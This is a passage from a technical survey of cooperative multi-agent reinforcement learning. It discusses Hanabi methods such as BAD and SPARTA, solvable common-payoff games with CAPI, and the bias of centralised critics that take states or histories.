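In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) approximated both. Their algorithm, BAD, stores a separate probability distribution for each card instead of one distribution over complete hands. After each action, it samples hands from this belief, checks which of them would have led to that action under the current prescription, and adjusts the probabilities for each card. Keeping the distributions separate loses most of the connections between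 cards. For example, the belief cannot represent that exactly one of two cards is playable.

To form the prescription, the players use a neural network that gives separate action probabilities for each possible private observation. They draw actions from these probabilities using a shared random seed, so everyone knows the whole prescription without communicating.

BAD averaged 24.174 points in the two-player game. A recurrent network that received beliefs from hints and card counts, but no inferences from the partner's choices, averaged 23.919. In BAD's games, roughly 40% of the information about hidden cards came from conventions. For example, a hint about red or yellow meant that the partner should play its newest card, and the partner did so more than 80% of the time. BAD averaged 23.917 under the strict rules, which give zero points to a team that makes three mistakes.

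### Search on top of a fixed policy

Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, kept the belief exact and restricted the choice of policies instead. Their method, SPARTA, starts from a blueprint, a complete policy that all players know, and improves on it during play. In the simplest version, only one player searches while the others follow the blueprint, so the searching player faces a POMDP and can track the exact probability of each hand it might hold. It tries each action on sampled hands, simulates the rest of the game with everyone following the blueprint, and picks the action with the best average score.

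If two players searched independently, each would misread the other's actions, because those actions would no longer follow the blueprint. In multi-agent search, each player therefore repeats the partner's search for every private history the partner might have. This can multiply the computation by nearly ten million. The players agree on a limit in advance and can postpone the calculation until later hints have ruled out enough possibilities. With one hand-written blueprint, single-agent search took about two core-hours per game and multi-agent search took about 90.

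Starting from a learned blueprint called SAD, the average score under the strict rules rose as follows:

| Two-player Hanabi | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| **Blueprint alone** | 24.08 | 56.1% |
| **One player searches** | 24.53 | 71.1% |
| **Both players search** | 24.61 | 75.5% |

Lerer and colleagues also prove that search cannot lower the expected score by more than 2TΔ|A|/√N, where T is the length of the game, Δ the range of possible scores, |A| the number of actions and N the number of simulated games per move. For a game of 65 turns with 20 actions, this bound falls below one point only after more than four billion simulations per move, so the measured scores are much better evidence than the bound.

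Some shuffles make 25 points impossible, and nobody knows the highest possible average. Foerster and colleagues give 24.9 as the best known result for two players who cheat by looking at their own cards, and SPARTA is within 0.3 points of that.

Later methods mainly made search more practical. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) replaces the exact belief with a learned approximation. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) adjusts the policy network during play instead of listing alternatives. In 180 seconds it can search one move ahead for each of two players, which would otherwise mean listing about 20²⁰ joint policies. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists 24.62 ± 0.03 as the best two-player score at that time, which is indistinguishable from SPARTA's 24.61. The best scores for three, four and five players were 24.83, 24.96 and 24.94, all from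 adding SPARTA to a hand-written strategy that encodes information for every teammate in a single hint.

### Games with a known optimum

*Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues, 2021) uses games small enough to solve exactly, because a Hanabi score does not show how close a method is to the optimum.

In one of them, each of two players receives card I or card II. Player 1 chooses A, B or C, and player 2 sees the choice and then answers a, b or c. If player 1 chooses B and player 2 answers b, they earn 8 whatever their cards are. They can always earn 10 if player 1 chooses C with card I and A with card II, because player 2 then knows both cards and can pick the right answer. But neither player can switch from the first convention to the second alone. They earn 0 if player 1 stops choosing B while player 2 still answers b, and 4 if player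 2 changes its answer to B.

A learner that uses public beliefs can evaluate "C with card I, A with card II" as a single choice, and the next belief assigns probability 1 to the correct card. On six games of this kind, Q-learning over public beliefs always found the optimum. Independent Q-learning solved three of the games, and an actor-critic method with a centralised critic solved one.

For larger games, Sokota and colleagues developed CAPI. Its networks receive the public history and, for each player, a list of the private information consistent with the prescriptions so far. These inputs determine the belief exactly but take less space than the belief itself. Like BAD, CAPI learns separate action probabilities for each piece of private information. It uses these probabilities to propose 10,000 complete prescriptions, then scores each one by adding its expected immediate reward to the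 estimated value of the beliefs that could follow. The networks learn from the prescription with the highest score.

In the game Trade Comm, each player receives one of 12 items, says one of 12 words, and then privately requests a trade. The team earns 1 if both requests are correct. Player 1 alone has 12¹², or about 8.9 × 10¹², ways to assign words to items. About one in 18,600 of these gives every item its own word, so 10,000 random candidates have a fair chance of including one. CAPI found an optimal policy in 30 of 32 runs, while five other learning algorithms found none in 32 runs each. In a small version of bridge with more than 50,000 states, CAPI succeeded in 18 of 32 runs and the others never did.

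CAPI still tracks the exact belief, so it cannot handle a game as large as Hanabi. BAD can handle Hanabi, but Sokota and colleagues report that its approximations prevent it from solving even the game with the two conventions.

### Critics that take states or histories

Most multi-agent reinforcement learning uses neither public beliefs nor occupancy states. In the common actor-critic design, each agent has an actor that chooses actions based on that agent's own history. During training, a critic estimates expected rewards, and the actor is adjusted according to whether its actions turned out better or worse than expected. Because the agents do not need the critic after training, it can use information that they lack.

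*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives example code for MAPPO, a popular method of this kind, in which the critic's only input is the global state. The critic in *Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the state with a summary of the joint history and some of the agents' estimated beliefs. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) considers teams in which the learner controls only some of the agents, and compares critics with and without the other agents' histories.

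A critic that takes only the state can mislead the actors. Suppose the tiger agents plan to listen three times and then open the door away from the majority of their growls. Before the third growl, the plan's remaining value to an agent depends on what it has heard:

| Agent's first two growls | True remaining value | Estimate from the tiger's position alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Both from the same side** | 7.40 | 4.05 |
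| **One from each side** | −5.74 | 4.05 |

The critic averages over everything the agents might have heard, so it rates the plan the same in both cases. An agent that has heard conflicting growls would then learn to continue a plan that loses points. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that state-based critics can bias the gradient that actors follow. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* rejects the world state as an input in zero-sum games for a related reason, since the value of a position depends on what the opponent believes.

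Adding the joint history removes this bias. For an unfamiliar task, the 2024 paper recommends first trying a critic that takes both history and state. It also proves that a centralised critic based on histories gives the same expected gradient as separate critics that each use one agent's history, though with more variance. Using such a critic is therefore not enough to get a team out of a poor convention like the one worth 8 points.

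A joint history also leaves out the policies that produced it. In the earlier three-step tiger example, the same joint history was worth 5.7 under one plan and −2 under another. A critic that does not take the policy as an input can return only one value for that history. That value may be right for the current policy, but the critic must learn a new one when the policy changes, and it cannot compare the two plans in advance. The problem is worse for a critic that uses only one agent's history. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that centralised values are more stable and easier to update after a policy change.

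An occupancy state includes the effect of past policies, but it is a difficult input for a network. In *A Fine tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling*, Sokota, Hu and colleagues noted that some multi-agent problems would require a belief model that takes policies as input, but that nobody had yet trained one successfully. In October 2026, Escudie and colleagues still described the very large decision space as the main difficulty with occupancy states.

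The experiments give only a rough idea of how much a team loses by using a history-based value function. Dibangoye and Buffet's comparison includes one such learner, RLaR, which scored 4.46 on the tiger problem at horizon 4 and 6.65 at horizon 5, about 0.35 below the optimum each time, but matched the best known values on box pushing at horizons 3 and 4. The gap is much larger in the six small games, where the history-based learner solved one and the public-belief learner solved all six. However, the public-belief learner also chose whole prescriptions instead of single actions, which may explain much of its advantage. To measure the critic's effect, an experiment would have to keep the actors the same and change only the critic's input.
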